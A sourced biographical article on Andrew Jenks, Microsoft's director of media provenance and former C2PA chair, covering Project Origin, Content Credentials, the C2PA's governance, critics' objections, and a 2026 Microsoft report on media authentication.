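# Andrew Jenks, Microsoft's director of media provenance and former chair of the C2PA

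## His work at Microsoft and in Project Origin

Andrew Jenks is a program manager at Microsoft who directs the company's work on media provenance, the recorded origin and editing history of a photo, video, sound recording or document. He has also chaired the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes Content Credentials, an open standard for attaching signed provenance information to a file. He is not the American filmmaker of the same name. He worked on protecting films and music against copying for much of his documented career before moving to provenance.

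### A signed photograph

Suppose a news agency photographs a flooded street and publishes the picture with a Content Credential. The agency's software computes a cryptographic hash of the image, a short code that changes completely if even one bit of the image data changes. The software writes this hash into a manifest, a record of how the file was made and what has happened to it since, along with anything else the agency wants to state, such as the date and place. The agency signs the manifest with a private key that only it holds. A certificate from an authority that has checked the agency's identity links the key to the agency's name.

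When an editor crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program writes a new manifest that lists the crop, holds a hash of the cropped image and points back to the original. The editor's organisation signs this manifest too, so a reader can follow the chain of manifests. If somebody crops the picture in a program that leaves the old manifest in the file, the image no longer matches the hash and the check fails, although the manifest's signature is still valid. A forger can't fix this by changing the hash in the manifest, because the signature covers the manifest, and signing it again in the agency's name requires the agency's key. The forger could sign with his own key, but the signature would then be in his name.

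Deleting the manifest is much easier, and a website may do so without bad intent when it recompresses uploads. The reader then has a picture of unknown history. A missing manifest is not evidence of forgery, because the checking software cannot distinguish a genuine photograph that has lost its manifest from a fake that never had one.

According to a Council of Europe slide deck, a manifest guarantees only that a file came from whoever signed it and hasn't been altered since. Jenks gave a broader description in March 2023 at *We Hold These Truths*, an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He said provenance lets a publisher "bind basic facts to a piece of media in a way that's unforgeable". "Unforgeable" describes the binding better than the facts, because an agency that enters the wrong street as the location and signs it will still produce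 a manifest that passes every check.

### From rights management to provenance

Jenks gives the fullest list of his posts on his undated Microsoft staff page, *Andrew Jenks*. He writes that he leads the Azure Media Security team (Azure is Microsoft's cloud business) and directs the team behind PlayReady, a digital rights management system that he says over a thousand streaming services use. He also represents Microsoft as a director of two industry bodies, the Blu-ray Disc Association, which sets the standards for the disc format, and the body behind the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), a copy-protection system, whose name the page garbles. He mentions chairing the C2PA, so he must have written the text after that body was founded in February 2021. It is unclear how long after, and he may have given up some of these posts since.

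Rights management enforces the terms on which a customer may use a film or a song. With PlayReady, according to Microsoft's *Product Overview*, a provider can set when a file expires, how often it can be played, at what resolution and on what type of screen. Provenance gives viewers information about where a file came from but does not restrict how they use it.

Jenks and some colleagues have patents in both rights management and media provenance. Patent Leaderboard's *Andrew Lee Jenks*, an entry in a patent index, lists four Microsoft patents in his name. The first, from August 2021, concerns content under several rights management systems at once. The other three, from 2022 to 2025, concern checking the integrity of media and establishing provenance during live streaming. Samuel Wenker is a co-inventor on all four, and John Simmons on the first and the last. The index is weaker evidence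 than the patents themselves, but its list suggests that Jenks and some colleagues applied their experience of protected streaming to provenance. Patents can take years to issue, so the dates don't show when he changed subject.

His job titles give a rough chronology. An undated listing by the conference organiser IQPC for two anti-piracy talks calls Jenks "Senior Program Manager, PlayReady Content Protection". This is probably his oldest title on record, because "senior" normally ranks below "principal" at Microsoft, and C2PA (2022) called him Principal Program Manager in its release of 26 January that year. By March 2023 he had two titles, and CSIS introduced him as both principal program manager for Azure Media Security and director of Microsoft's media provenance investments across the company. Smith's *Fighting the fakes*, an interview in the spring 2025 issue of *Technology Record*,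 a magazine published with Microsoft's support, gives only the directorship. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, gives the same title in its biography *Andrew Jenks*, beside an event of November 2025.

His current role is a little less clear. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), by Young, Vaughan and colleagues, lists him as the third of twelve authors and places him at Microsoft in January 2026. Microsoft's *Project Provenance*, a 2026 page about research into how people understand provenance signals, calls him Principal Lead Program Manager, a title it may have copied from his old staff page. Most likely, "principal lead program manager" is his grade and "director of media provenance" is his role, as the double introduction at CSIS suggests.

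CSIS and ITIF both credit Jenks with "more than 30 years in the computer science industry", as does IBC's *Andrew Jenks*, an undated speaker biography from the broadcasting trade's annual conference. None of the three mentions an earlier employer or the year he joined Microsoft. Their wording is almost identical, so they look like copies of one text, presumably his own or Microsoft's, and count as one piece of evidence. If the figure was right in March 2023, he started work by early 1993.

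One project from his time as director was a phone app that applies the C2PA standard to photographs from war zones, with Azure handling translation and distribution. Jenks presented it at the CSIS event with Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, which specialises in authenticating digital images. A Ukrainian group, the Anti-Corruption Headquarters, was using the app to document damage to cultural heritage. Ibrahim said this subject was chosen because buildings are inanimate and stand in known places, which made photographing them less risky than other work in a war. Jenks said the aim was to create a record that hostile parties could not later dismiss as altered.

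### AMP

Microsoft had been working on provenance since 2019, before the C2PA existed. Its first system was Authentication of Media via Provenance (AMP), which England, Malvar and colleagues described in *AMP* in January 2020. Jenks is the thirteenth of the paper's nineteen authors, but the names are in alphabetical order from the sixth onwards, so his position is little indication of his share of the work.

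A signature that proves where a video file came from breaks almost as soon as the file is distributed on the internet. Content distribution networks, the companies that keep copies of a video close to its viewers, re-encode it for different screens and connection speeds. Every re-encoding changes the data and therefore the hash. AMP therefore let a publisher sign many versions of one work, and let distributors sign the versions they made themselves.

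1. The publisher encodes the video at several quality levels and assigns identifiers.
2. A tool hides a watermark with the identifier in the media, as a fallback for copies that lose their other data.
3. A second tool writes the manifest. For video it hashes the stream in chunks of a few seconds each, since a player can't wait for a whole film to arrive before checking it.
4. The publisher signs the manifest with its key.
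5. The publisher registers a hash of the manifest, with a copyright line, on a shared ledger that a consortium of media companies would govern. The ledger issues a signed receipt.
6. The publisher uploads the manifest to a public database and releases the video.

A distributor that makes further copies repeats the steps from the third onwards, and its manifests point back to the publisher's.

The viewer's browser or player hashes the chunks and queries the AMP service for a manifest that contains those hashes. It then checks the publisher's signature and the ledger's receipt. If it finds no manifest, it looks for the watermark. England and colleagues built a browser extension that did this for YouTube videos, though it had to download a second copy of each stream to get chunks of the right size. The extension showed a green check mark for registered videos and left the icon blank for any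 other video.

England and colleagues expected the ledger to receive up to a billion new entries a day at internet scale, or about 11,600 a second, and even their slowest set-up handled about 30,000 a second in tests. Their estimate for the database is less reliable. They put the index at 1.4 terabytes, small enough for one large machine, but at their own 64 bytes per entry that figure covers only the 22 billion chunks of original video they expected each year. Including re-encoded copies would bring the total to 2.2 trillion chunks and the index to about 140 terabytes. The error doesn't rule out the design, which allows the index to be split across machines.

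England and colleagues acknowledged a harder problem that they did not solve. A dishonest distributor can sign a manifest declaring that a doctored video is a faithful re-encoding of somebody else's original, and AMP cannot test the claim. The chain of signatures shows who vouches for a file but not whether they can be trusted, and England and colleagues left it to the viewer's software to decide which signers to believe.

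According to Smith, the later Content Credentials standard kept the core of AMP's design, which pairs a detailed manifest with a cryptographic signature. AMP's inventors had also hoped that manifests would eventually be embedded in the media files themselves, with the separate database used only until media formats and browsers supported this.

### Project Origin

A provenance system works only if publishers sign their content, and Microsoft is not a news organisation. Two other groups had been working on the same problem. The BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada had a joint project, for which the BBC built a browser extension that compared the sound of a playing video with the original. The New York Times had studied what readers want to know about photographs they see online, and found that familiar details such as date, place and source increased trust more than descriptions of technology did. The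 groups learned of one another largely through meetings of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit forum, especially one in London in May 2019. They merged their efforts as Project Origin.

*Multi-Stakeholder Media Provenance Management to Counter Synthetic Media Risks in News Publishing*, a paper by Aythora, Burke-Agüero and colleagues for the IBC conference, set out the plan. It focused mainly on the hijacking of news brands. People increasingly see news on social media, away from publishers' own sites, and a forger can exploit trust built over decades by adding a familiar logo or a fake of a known presenter. Project Origin would use AMP to let viewers confirm which publisher a story came from, whatever site it appeared on, and detect any tampering along the way.

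The partners kept the project narrow. They would not try to detect deepfakes in general or judge whether a story was true. They did not object to people sharing authentic clips, and the paper states that Origin is not a rights management system, a distinction worth making because one of its authors also ran PlayReady. They also provided for people whom a stricter system might have shut out. Small newsrooms could have Microsoft's cloud service make their manifests, and a recognised organisation could vouch for material from a reporter whose identity had to stay secret.

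Microsoft's *Project Origin* page illustrated the idea with a red seal for media that fail the check and a green one for media that pass. Aythora and colleagues expected most media to have no provenance at first, so they asked for a third, neutral signal to keep viewers from distrusting media just because a manifest was missing. According to Engadget's *News outlets will digitally watermark content to limit misinformation* (2020), a coalition of publishers and Microsoft planned to try the technology before that year's US presidential election.

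Jenks is one of the paper's 25 authors, again listed alphabetically. On his staff page he calls himself "heavily involved" in Project Origin, which fits the authorship, but the paper names the four organisations as founders and doesn't single him out. Aythora and colleagues credit AMP jointly to Microsoft Research and the Azure Media Services team, which is the clearest hint about his part. As a manager of media security at Azure, he more plausibly worked on the engineering than the research, though neither paper specifies who did what.

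According to Microsoft's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media*, Project Origin's technical specification has since moved to the C2PA, and its news-specific work has moved to the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. The move to the IPTC had happened by spring 2025, when Smith described Origin as an IPTC project.

The IPTC now decides whose signature counts as a news publisher's, which cryptography alone cannot establish. According to IPTC's *Media Provenance* page, a publisher applies and proves its identity, a well-known certificate authority issues it a certificate, and the IPTC adds that certificate to a list that checking software can consult. The BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada were among the first to take part, and IPTC's *Certificate lists for the Verified News Publishers programme* also includes the German broadcaster WDR and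 Agence France-Presse. The IPTC vouches only for who the publisher is, not for the truth of what it publishes, the same limit that Project Origin set itself at the start.

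## His chairmanship of the C2PA

Jenks chaired the C2PA from its founding in February 2021, or very soon after, until sometime between late October 2025 and mid-April 2026. The founders set up the C2PA to merge the technical work of Project Origin with that of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that wanted to give creators a way to claim authorship.

### How the C2PA makes decisions

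The C2PA is a project of the Joint Development Foundation, a non-profit affiliated with the Linux Foundation. The non-profit gives standards groups a legal entity and ready-made contracts, so competing companies can start work without negotiating their own.

Members join at one of three levels. Steering members join by invitation, and each has a seat on the steering committee. General members may take part in any working group but have no seat. Contributors may join only the working groups that the committee opens to them, and cannot vote when a decision goes to a ballot. In an undated slide deck, C2PA lists the fees as $27,000 for steering members, $5,000 for general members and nothing for contributors, not counting Linux Foundation membership.

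The steering committee admits members, oversees the working groups and approves each specification before publication. It tries to reach consensus, but if it can't, a proposal needs the votes of three quarters of the active steering members. Each company has one vote, however many employees it sends. If all eleven current members are active, a proposal needs nine votes, so any three companies can block it.

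The chair leads the committee, calls its meetings and votes, manages the finances, tracks the working groups' progress and answers appeals. He may delegate this work. The office carries no vote, because votes belong to member companies. It also has no fixed term, so the committee can choose a new chair at any time. Under the charter in the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025), consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition, and the chair decides whether it has been reached. That version of the charter, dated 29 October 2025, is online in an unofficial copy, so its wording is less certain than that of the earlier charter.

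The C2PA's technical working group, which has its own chair, writes the specification. Leonard Rosenthol, a senior principal scientist at Adobe, chaired the group when the C2PA published version 1.0 in January 2022. The group had to decide what a manifest may contain, where to store it, how cryptography should reveal tampering and how to recover a manifest that a file has lost. Once the group approves a draft, the C2PA's chair or a deputy presents it to the steering committee, and the chair publishes it if the committee agrees. Jenks may well have contributed to the design, given his work on AMP, but chairing the C2PA didn't require him to.

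Members of the technical working group must also license any patents essential to the specification free of charge, unless they give notice of an exclusion before the committee adopts the specification. Without such a rule, a company could help write a standard and then charge anyone who used it. Microsoft holds provenance patents that list Jenks as an inventor, but it is unclear whether any are essential to Content Credentials.

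### Appointment and titles

No announcement of Jenks's appointment has been found. C2PA (2021) named no chair in its founding release of 22 February 2021, in which Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, spoke for the company. The best evidence is the Joint Development Foundation's earlier membership agreement for the C2PA, which is undated but lists Jenks as "Initial Chairperson" and the six founders as the initial steering committee. The first dated mention of him as chair is from 13 May 2021, when Twitter joined the committee and C2PA (2021) quoted him in that role. He was therefore chair within three months of the founding, and most likely from the start.

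Sources from the autumn of 2024 give his title differently. The Linux Foundation's *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee* (2024) listed him as "Executive Chair" on 5 September, and C2PA (2024) used the same title a week later when announcing Amazon's membership. On 13 September, the programme for IBC's *Panel* (2024), on tracing content, listed him as "Executive Director". The heading of his IBC speaker biography also used that title, but the text described him as chair.

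Jenks's three titles at the C2PA probably refer to one job. Neither version of the charter creates an executive director. The earlier membership agreement lists Jenks as the C2PA's signatory, with the title "Chairperson" and an email address that begins "executivedirector". The October 2025 version gives his title as "Executive Director". The later charter makes the chair the project's "Series Manager", a legal role that would explain why his name is on its contracts.

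### From disinformation to AI labels

The dated record of Jenks's chairmanship consists mostly of press releases. Organisations usually prepare the quotations in them with communications staff, and the press contacts on the early C2PA releases were mainly Adobe employees and a public relations firm. These quotations are good evidence of the office Jenks held and the C2PA's official position on a given day, but they don't establish what he argued for in the steering committee, whether he recruited a new member, or whether he chose the words.

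At its founding, the C2PA said it existed to counter disinformation, misinformation and online content fraud. When C2PA (2021) published the draft specification on 1 September, it again put disinformation first. Jenks described the draft as an effort "to protect people from fabricated and manipulated media". He asked industry, academics, civil society and the public for "rigorous review", with comments open until 30 November.

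Version 1.0 followed on 26 January 2022, less than two months after comments closed. Jenks called it "a watershed moment in trusted media online" in a statement that C2PA published as Microsoft's, alongside quotations from other steering committee members. He also said Microsoft was proud to have helped "develop and lead" the work. He was speaking for his employer while chairing a body that included its competitors, which the charter permits.

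Sony joined the committee that March, bringing expertise in hardware. In C2PA's *Industry Leaders Advancing Digital Media Transparency and Global Adoption of Content Provenance* (2022), Jenks welcomed the company to the work on a standard "to combat mis/disinformation online". He did not use the term "mis/disinformation" again in later membership announcements or at the launch of the icon.

Generative AI became prominent in 2023. Version 1.3 of the specification, released that April, added features for disclosing its use. In June Publicis became the first advertising group on the committee, and C2PA (2023) cited the rapid growth of AI, as well as misinformation, as a reason for having a standard. Jenks spoke more broadly of "establishing trust across all online media".

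On 10 October 2023 the C2PA launched an official icon, a small pin containing the letters "CR". According to C2PA's *Introducing Official Content Credentials Icon* (2023), the design took two years. Moving the cursor over the icon opens a panel with details such as who published the item, when and where they made it, and which tools they used, including any generative AI. Information about identity is optional. Adobe, Microsoft, Publicis, Leica, Nikon and Truepic were among the companies that planned to use the icon, and the C2PA hoped it would one day be as familiar as the copyright symbol. Jenks said it would help consumers make "quick, informed, and necessary decisions" about what they consume and share.

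The "CR" icon shows only that a file has Content Credentials, which an AI-generated picture can have as easily as a news photograph. The C2PA therefore claimed too much when it promoted the icon as a "signal of trustworthy digital content". Project Origin had planned separate seals for media that passed and failed its check, but viewers who see the "CR" icon have to open the panel and judge the file themselves.

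Four large technology companies joined the steering committee in 2024, and most of the news about them concerned AI:

| Announcement | What the company brought | What Jenks said |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 8 February | A plan to explore using Content Credentials in its own products | Its membership was "an important validation" of the C2PA's approach |
| OpenAI, 7 May | Credentials already attached to DALL·E 3 images, and planned for Sora videos | OpenAI would bring "an important voice" to work on the standard |
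| Meta, 5 September | Use of credentials to help label AI images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads | Content Credentials were "reaching a tipping point of adoption" |
| Amazon, 12 September | A commitment to attach credentials to images from its Titan generator | Adoption in tools for newsrooms and consumers furthered the C2PA's mission |

C2PA (2024) presented Google's arrival as a gain for transparency in general. Three months later, when OpenAI joined, C2PA (2024) described its mission as increasing transparency "as AI-generated content becomes more prevalent". Jenks cited support from standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), interest from policymakers and use by businesses as evidence of the "tipping point", but gave no figures.

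The original plan for countering disinformation relied on honest publishers to sign authentic material so that audiences could recognise it. Labelling AI images relies instead on the company that runs an image generator to sign each picture as it is made, and on a platform such as Facebook to read the manifest and display a label. A person who wants to deceive can use a generator that doesn't sign its pictures, or delete the manifest before posting. The labels therefore mostly help with pictures whose makers aren't trying to hide where they came from.

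The change of emphasis was gradual. In the founding release, Horvitz had already warned that advances in AI were making deception worse. Announcements about AI companies naturally focus on AI, but Amazon also planned to build credentials into a video-processing service used by news organisations and sports broadcasters, which was close to Project Origin's original aim. Through September 2024, the C2PA's standard description of itself still referred to "the prevalence of misleading information online". By July 2026, after Jenks had left the chair, the C2PA had dropped the phrase (C2PA, 2026).

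### Membership

Jenks is quoted in announcements that seven companies had joined the steering committee, from Twitter in 2021 to Amazon in 2024. Some companies have left the committee. C2PA's *Membership* lists Arm as a general member and Intel and X, formerly Twitter, as contributors. Intel was still on the committee in September 2024. Of the six founders, Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and Truepic remain on it. The list is undated, but it is from late July 2026 or later because it includes TikTok, which joined the committee then.

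In a spring 2025 interview in Technology Record's *Issue 36*, Jenks said the C2PA had grown "from a handful of members in 2021 to over 250 today". He must have been counting contributors, since even the 2026 list has only 48 steering and general members. About nine in ten of the nearly 500 names on that list are contributors, who pay no membership fee and have little say in decisions. The growth shows wide interest in the standard, but a company can join as a contributor without ever signing a file.

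In February 2026, the C2PA reported that more than 6,000 "members and affiliates" had live applications of Content Credentials (C2PA, 2026). That total is much larger than Jenks's count, but it includes affiliates, so comparing the two doesn't show growth.

### The succession

Jenks was still chair in December 2024, when he appeared on a podcast that accompanied Avid's *Transparency and Trust* (2024). The latest evidence that he held the post is from autumn 2025. The membership agreement of 29 October lists him as the C2PA's signatory, and ITIF's biography of him for an event planned for 5 November on Capitol Hill described him as chair. Neither is conclusive, because organisations often leave old names on forms and reuse old biographies.

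The postponed event took place on 5 March 2026, and ITIF's *Context Matters* (2026) does not list Jenks among the speakers. He could have missed it for many reasons, so his absence doesn't show that he had stepped down. Clement Wolf was on the panel, but only as a Google employee.

Dan Dzuban of Sony held the chair after Jenks and before Wolf. CEPIC's *Agenda for IPTC Media Provenance Summit now announced* listed him as a speaker at the Toronto summit on 16 April 2026 and gave his title as the C2PA's "Acting Chair". IPTC's report on the summit called him the current chair of the steering committee, which is the same post under the charter. Jenks had therefore left the chair by mid-April 2026, after about five years.

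Wolf had taken over by 27 July 2026, when C2PA (2026) quoted him as its chair about TikTok's promotion from general to steering member. He is director of responsible AI strategy in Google's trust and safety division, according to ITIF's *Clement Wolf*.

The C2PA's list of announcements, *News*, has no entry for either change of chair. This means little, since the list has no entries between 2 October 2024 and 22 January 2026, and the C2PA had not announced Jenks's appointment there either. No public explanation of his departure has been found. He was still at Microsoft in January 2026, so if he gave up the chair before then, it is unlikely that he did so because he was leaving the company.

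## His arguments in interviews and the objections to them

Jenks has mostly explained his views to sympathetic hosts. Avid, an editing software company that interviewed him for its podcast in December 2024, is a C2PA member. Smith's spring 2025 interview ran in a magazine that Microsoft supports. Ho's *Fighting deepfakes with more transparency about AI* (2024) is a feature on Microsoft's news site. Axios' *Inside the battle to label digital content as AI-generated media spreads* (2024) quotes him only praising Google's membership, in the words of the C2PA's press release. In print, none of these interviewers pressed him on an objection, so most of the published replies to critics come from the C2PA or his Microsoft colleagues.

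### Trust and truth

In his March 2023 presentation at CSIS, Jenks distinguished transparency from trust. "Trust flows from the user backwards," he said, meaning that readers choose which newspapers to believe. A newspaper should give them a way to confirm that a story under its name is its own. The C2PA provides a way to do this, and readers still decide whether to trust the newspaper.

This partly answers the objection that a verified origin doesn't make content true, because on this account nobody claims that it does. The C2PA concedes the same point in its public explainer, saying that provenance alone "cannot tell you whether the digital content is true, accurate or factual". Jessica Young, later a co-author of the 2026 Microsoft report, told Ho that Microsoft wants to give people context, not tell them what to trust.

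Jenks was less careful later in the same presentation. He said the app for photographing war damage was built "to determine accuracy of current images" and that "math doesn't lie". The mathematics can't show who shelled a church or whether someone staged the scene. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critical study of the specification, C2PA advocates have sometimes overstated what the technology delivers. Jenks's remark about accuracy fits that complaint.

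Footen, Silverman and Michael (2026) point out in *Why Content Provenance Won't Solve the Trust Problem* that a viewer watching genuine footage of a real person still has to decide whether to believe what the person says. They nevertheless consider provenance necessary, which is close to Jenks's own position.

### Which parts did AI change?

Jenks told Avid that asking whether AI created an image is "passe". He would rather ask which parts AI altered, how, and at what point in the work. He added that the media industry lacked the vocabulary to answer.

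Suppose a photographer uses an AI tool to remove a litter bin from a picture of a protest, and the tool fills the gap with invented pavement. A label limited to "AI" or "not AI" would mislead either way. Calling the picture "AI" puts it in the same class as a picture of a protest that never happened, while calling it "not AI" hides the invented pavement. The label would also be the same if the photographer had removed a police officer. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, makes a similar complaint about AI-written text, where a yes-or-no label groups people who need help writing in a second language with people who want to deceive.

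A list of edits in a Content Credential could tell the reader much more:

| Question | What the record can contain |
|---|---|
| Where did the picture start? | A "created" entry from the camera |
| What did the editor work from? | An "opened" entry that points to the original, possibly with a thumbnail showing the bin |
| What changed, and who or what changed it? | An "edited" entry, with a field that attributes the change to AI |
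| Which part? | The coordinates of the altered area |
| When? | The order of the entries, and a time-stamp on the signature |

Readers of the list must still judge whether the change matters. docs.rs' *s2pa 0.1.0*, the documentation of a programming library for the standard, describes "edited" as a general label for changes that affect the meaning of the content. The label would apply equally well to removing the bin and removing the police officer.

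Most of this vocabulary existed before Jenks said it was missing. In October 2022 the specification gained a field that identifies AI edits, and in April 2023 it gained a way to mark regions, according to the version history in C2PA (2026), the text of specification 2.3. From September 2024, every standard manifest had to include a "created" or "opened" entry.

Version 2.3, which the C2PA announced in February 2026, added little on this point. The C2PA promised a "clearer editing history" and gave resizing, markup and redactions as examples. None of these is a term for an AI edit, and "redaction" here means removing a statement from the manifest, not an object from the picture. The specification also now recommends stating whether each list of edits is complete, a less prominent change that is more useful for answering Jenks's question. Without that statement, a reader who sees only "cropped"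 can't tell whether the software left out the AI removal.

Jenks spoke of "a new vernacular", so he may have meant everyday words for people rather than labels for software. The existing work on this is still coarse. Microsoft's Project Provenance offers creators two emblems, one for work made entirely by humans and one for work "co-created with AI". The second would apply to both the protest photograph and a picture that AI made almost entirely. For web text, the W3C AI Content Disclosure Community Group's *AI Content Disclosure for HTML* proposes labels for different degrees of AI involvement, but it is still a draft. The C2PA was still working on the problem in July 2026, when it announced a guide to help people understand how far AI had created or modified a file (C2PA, 2026).

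### One tool for several audiences

Jenks told Avid that he describes the C2PA's work to engineers as a security improvement, to marketing departments as brand protection, and to journalists as a way to keep attribution attached to their material. He called it "a Swiss army knife". This is a fair description of the design, since one signed manifest can do all three jobs, including carrying a credit that websites often drop along with the caption.

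The case for journalists is the weakest of the three. Version 2.0 of the specification, from January 2024, removed named people from several parts of the standard and introduced a default list of trusted certificates meant for hardware and software. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a review for the World Privacy Forum, describes how personal identity moved to an extension outside the core specification. A photographer who wanted her verified name on a picture therefore needed more than the core standard when Jenks spoke to Avid.

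Credentials protect the agency's brand only if viewers expect to see them, because a forger can copy its logo and post a fake with no credential. This is a good reason for Jenks to insist on education, which he told Smith was "imperative". He said everyone from children to pensioners needs ways to identify where content came from and to think critically about it. In the podcast he extended this to people in non-technical media jobs.

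Microsoft likewise says that the effect of provenance technology depends on how well people can interpret its signals. But Axios noted that the people most likely to share misinformation are often the least likely to notice labels. Jenks cited no evidence that education would change that.

He also gave Smith a six-part strategy against harmful AI content. He called it "our strategy", and it is best read as Microsoft's policy, since most of it lies outside his job:

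- a strong safety architecture
- durable provenance and watermarking
- protection of Microsoft's services from abusive content and conduct
- collaboration with industry, governments and civil society
- modernised legislation
- public awareness and education

### Recovering a lost credential

In Microsoft's strategy, "durable" means that a watermark and a fingerprint back up the manifest. As in AMP, the watermark carries an identifier. Software computes the fingerprint from the picture itself, so there is nothing in the file to delete, but a search by fingerprint usually finds near matches rather than exact ones. Jenks told Smith that Content Credentials are "even stronger" with both. The US National Security Agency also described this combination in guidance it wrote with Australian and other partners in January 2025.

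The C2PA's implementation guidance explains how the methods work together:

1. Before publication, the news agency hides an identifier in the picture as a watermark and stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository. It can also record the picture's fingerprint in the manifest.
2. A social network resizes the picture and drops the manifest.
3. A reader's software finds no manifest, so it reads the watermark and uses the identifier to request the stored copy.
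4. The software compares the picture's fingerprint with the one in the recovered manifest. A mismatch suggests that somebody has copied the watermark onto a different picture or altered this one.
5. If the watermark is missing too, the software searches by fingerprint and asks the reader to compare the results by eye.

The same search can reveal that somebody has swapped a manifest. In one of the C2PA's examples, a man takes a citizen journalist's old video of civil unrest, replaces her manifest with his own and presents the video as recent. A news producer searches the repository, finds her manifest with its earlier time-stamp, and decides not to trust his version.

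Somebody has to run the repository, and the reader's software has to know where to look. Quinn (2025) made the first point in slides for the IPTC, noting that Adobe keeps its own database. In May 2025, around the time of Smith's interview, the C2PA added a common method for searching different repositories. Microsoft has since become less keen on fingerprints. According to Technology Record's *Microsoft study highlights role of media provenance in tackling digital deception* (2026), the company recommends signed provenance with watermarking, and considers fingerprinting useful for manual investigation but expensive at scale.

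### Fakes that nobody labels

None of this helps with content that never had a credential. Axios raised this objection in 2024, noting that bad actors are unlikely to label their own AI content. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, published in October 2026, still describes credentials as opt-in and "silent when absent".

In his own reply, Jenks told Ho in October 2024 that as checking becomes easier, "people may become more skeptical of material that lacks specific provenance information". Fakes would then be easier to spot because honest material would be signed.

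How well this works depends on how much honest material is signed. For example, one picture in a hundred might be fake, with no fakes carrying a credential. If 5% of genuine pictures have credentials, an unsigned picture has about a 1% chance of being fake, so the missing credential is almost useless to a viewer. If 95% of genuine pictures have them, the chance rises to about 17%. That is a reason for more care, but five out of six unsigned pictures would still be genuine.

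The C2PA says in its explainer that people should not distrust media without Content Credentials, because it does not want a two-tier system in which unsigned media automatically count for less. Jenks does not strictly contradict this, since he was predicting what people may do, not advising them to do it. But his prediction describes the outcome that the C2PA says it wants to avoid. That outcome would disadvantage people with old cameras and those who leave out provenance for their own safety.

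Jenks has a stronger argument for labeling material whose makers are honest about it. At CSIS he mentioned parody, satire and creative work, which are deliberately inauthentic but not meant to deceive. He also said that no single technique would be enough against deepfakes, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft likewise wrote in *Together* (2024) that no single solution exists.

### Risks to the people who sign

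A signed record can endanger the person who made it. In July 2026 the human rights group WITNESS launched a report on this risk in Geneva, which it summarizes in *Reclaiming trust together* (2026). The report describes seven scenarios and three ways harm could arise: misuse through regulation, capture of the system's architecture, and faulty implementation.

Masnick quotes one of the scenarios at length. A documentary filmmaker installs editing software and enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the setting that stops this is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but the file includes her name. The case is hypothetical, but a bad default is enough to cause it, without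 any attack on the standard.

A government could also map a photographer's movements from the places and times recorded in her published work, even if no single file exposed her. Durable credentials could make this worse, because deleting a manifest from a picture does not delete the copy in a repository. The C2PA recommends that repositories let creators redact or remove their records and decide which ones the public may search.

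WITNESS is itself a C2PA member, and the C2PA drew on its work when assessing the standard's possible harms. Jacobo Castellanos, the report's lead author, called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust" at the launch, according to WITNESS.

The C2PA replies that identity is optional. Signers choose what to include, and a later editor can redact a statement such as the photographer's name. Both protections depend on the software and on people knowing about them, and Kaye and Dixon warn that actual products could override them. The press freedom group could also redact the filmmaker's name before publishing her clip, but it would already have seen the name.

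Microsoft's reply comes from its research on hiding who signed a file. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, explains that the standard's certificates always let the issuer recognise the signer, even when the public can't. Paquin, who co-wrote the 2026 Microsoft report with Jenks, compares four remedies:

| Method | Can viewers link a signer's files? | Can an issuer identify the signer? | Does it fit the current standard? |
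|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate the signer makes under a pseudonym | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| A new certificate for every file, as on Google's Pixel 10 phone | No | Yes | Yes |
| A signature that proves chosen facts, such as membership of a news agency, without naming the signer | No | No | No |
| A mathematical proof that a valid certificate exists, without showing it | No | No | Partly |

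Paquin built prototypes of the last two, which protect the signer best. With the proof, the original signing follows the standard, but existing checking software has to be changed to read the anonymised result. So in March 2026, a photographer who needed to hide from both the public and the issuer could not yet rely on ordinary C2PA tools.

No reply by Jenks himself to the privacy objection has been found. Paquin's methods hide the certificate, but the filmmaker's name was in a separate statement in the manifest, so they would not solve her problem. She needed software that left her name out unless she chose to add it.

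## The 2026 Microsoft report he co-wrote

Jenks and eleven Microsoft colleagues examined many of these weaknesses in *Media Integrity and Authentication: Status, Directions, and Futures*. The office of Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, commissioned the study, and the group worked on it for several months in 2025. The title page is dated January 2026, but Microsoft released the report on 19 February, with a summary, *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* (2026), on its research blog.

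Jenks is third in the author list, which isn't alphabetical. This suggests he had a substantial part in the work, but Young and colleagues don't say who did what. Jessica Young co-chaired the study, according to Microsoft's blog post *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online*, and she and Horvitz are its contacts. The findings are the group's and don't show what Jenks would have concluded alone. He probably also helped write the blog post, since its byline includes a "Principal Lead Program Manager", his title on the Project Provenance page.

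### Sixty outcomes on paper

Young and colleagues wanted to know what a checking tool could safely tell the public about an image, a video or a sound recording. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a cloud service makes the file, signs a manifest for it, hides a watermark in it and computes its fingerprint. Databases link the watermark and the fingerprint to a stored copy of the manifest.

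The group then listed what the tool might find after attacks, edits and technical faults. The manifest can match the file, fail to match it or be missing. The watermark and the fingerprint can each give one of five results, including a failed lookup. That makes 75 combinations, and the group counted 60 of them as possible.

| Confidence | Outcomes | What the tool finds |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | The file's own manifest matches it (16), or a watermark leads to a stored manifest that does (4) |
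| Low | 10 | A watermark leads to a stored manifest, but the file doesn't match it |
| Lowest | 18 | Only the fingerprint gives a match |
| None | 12 | No method gives a usable match |

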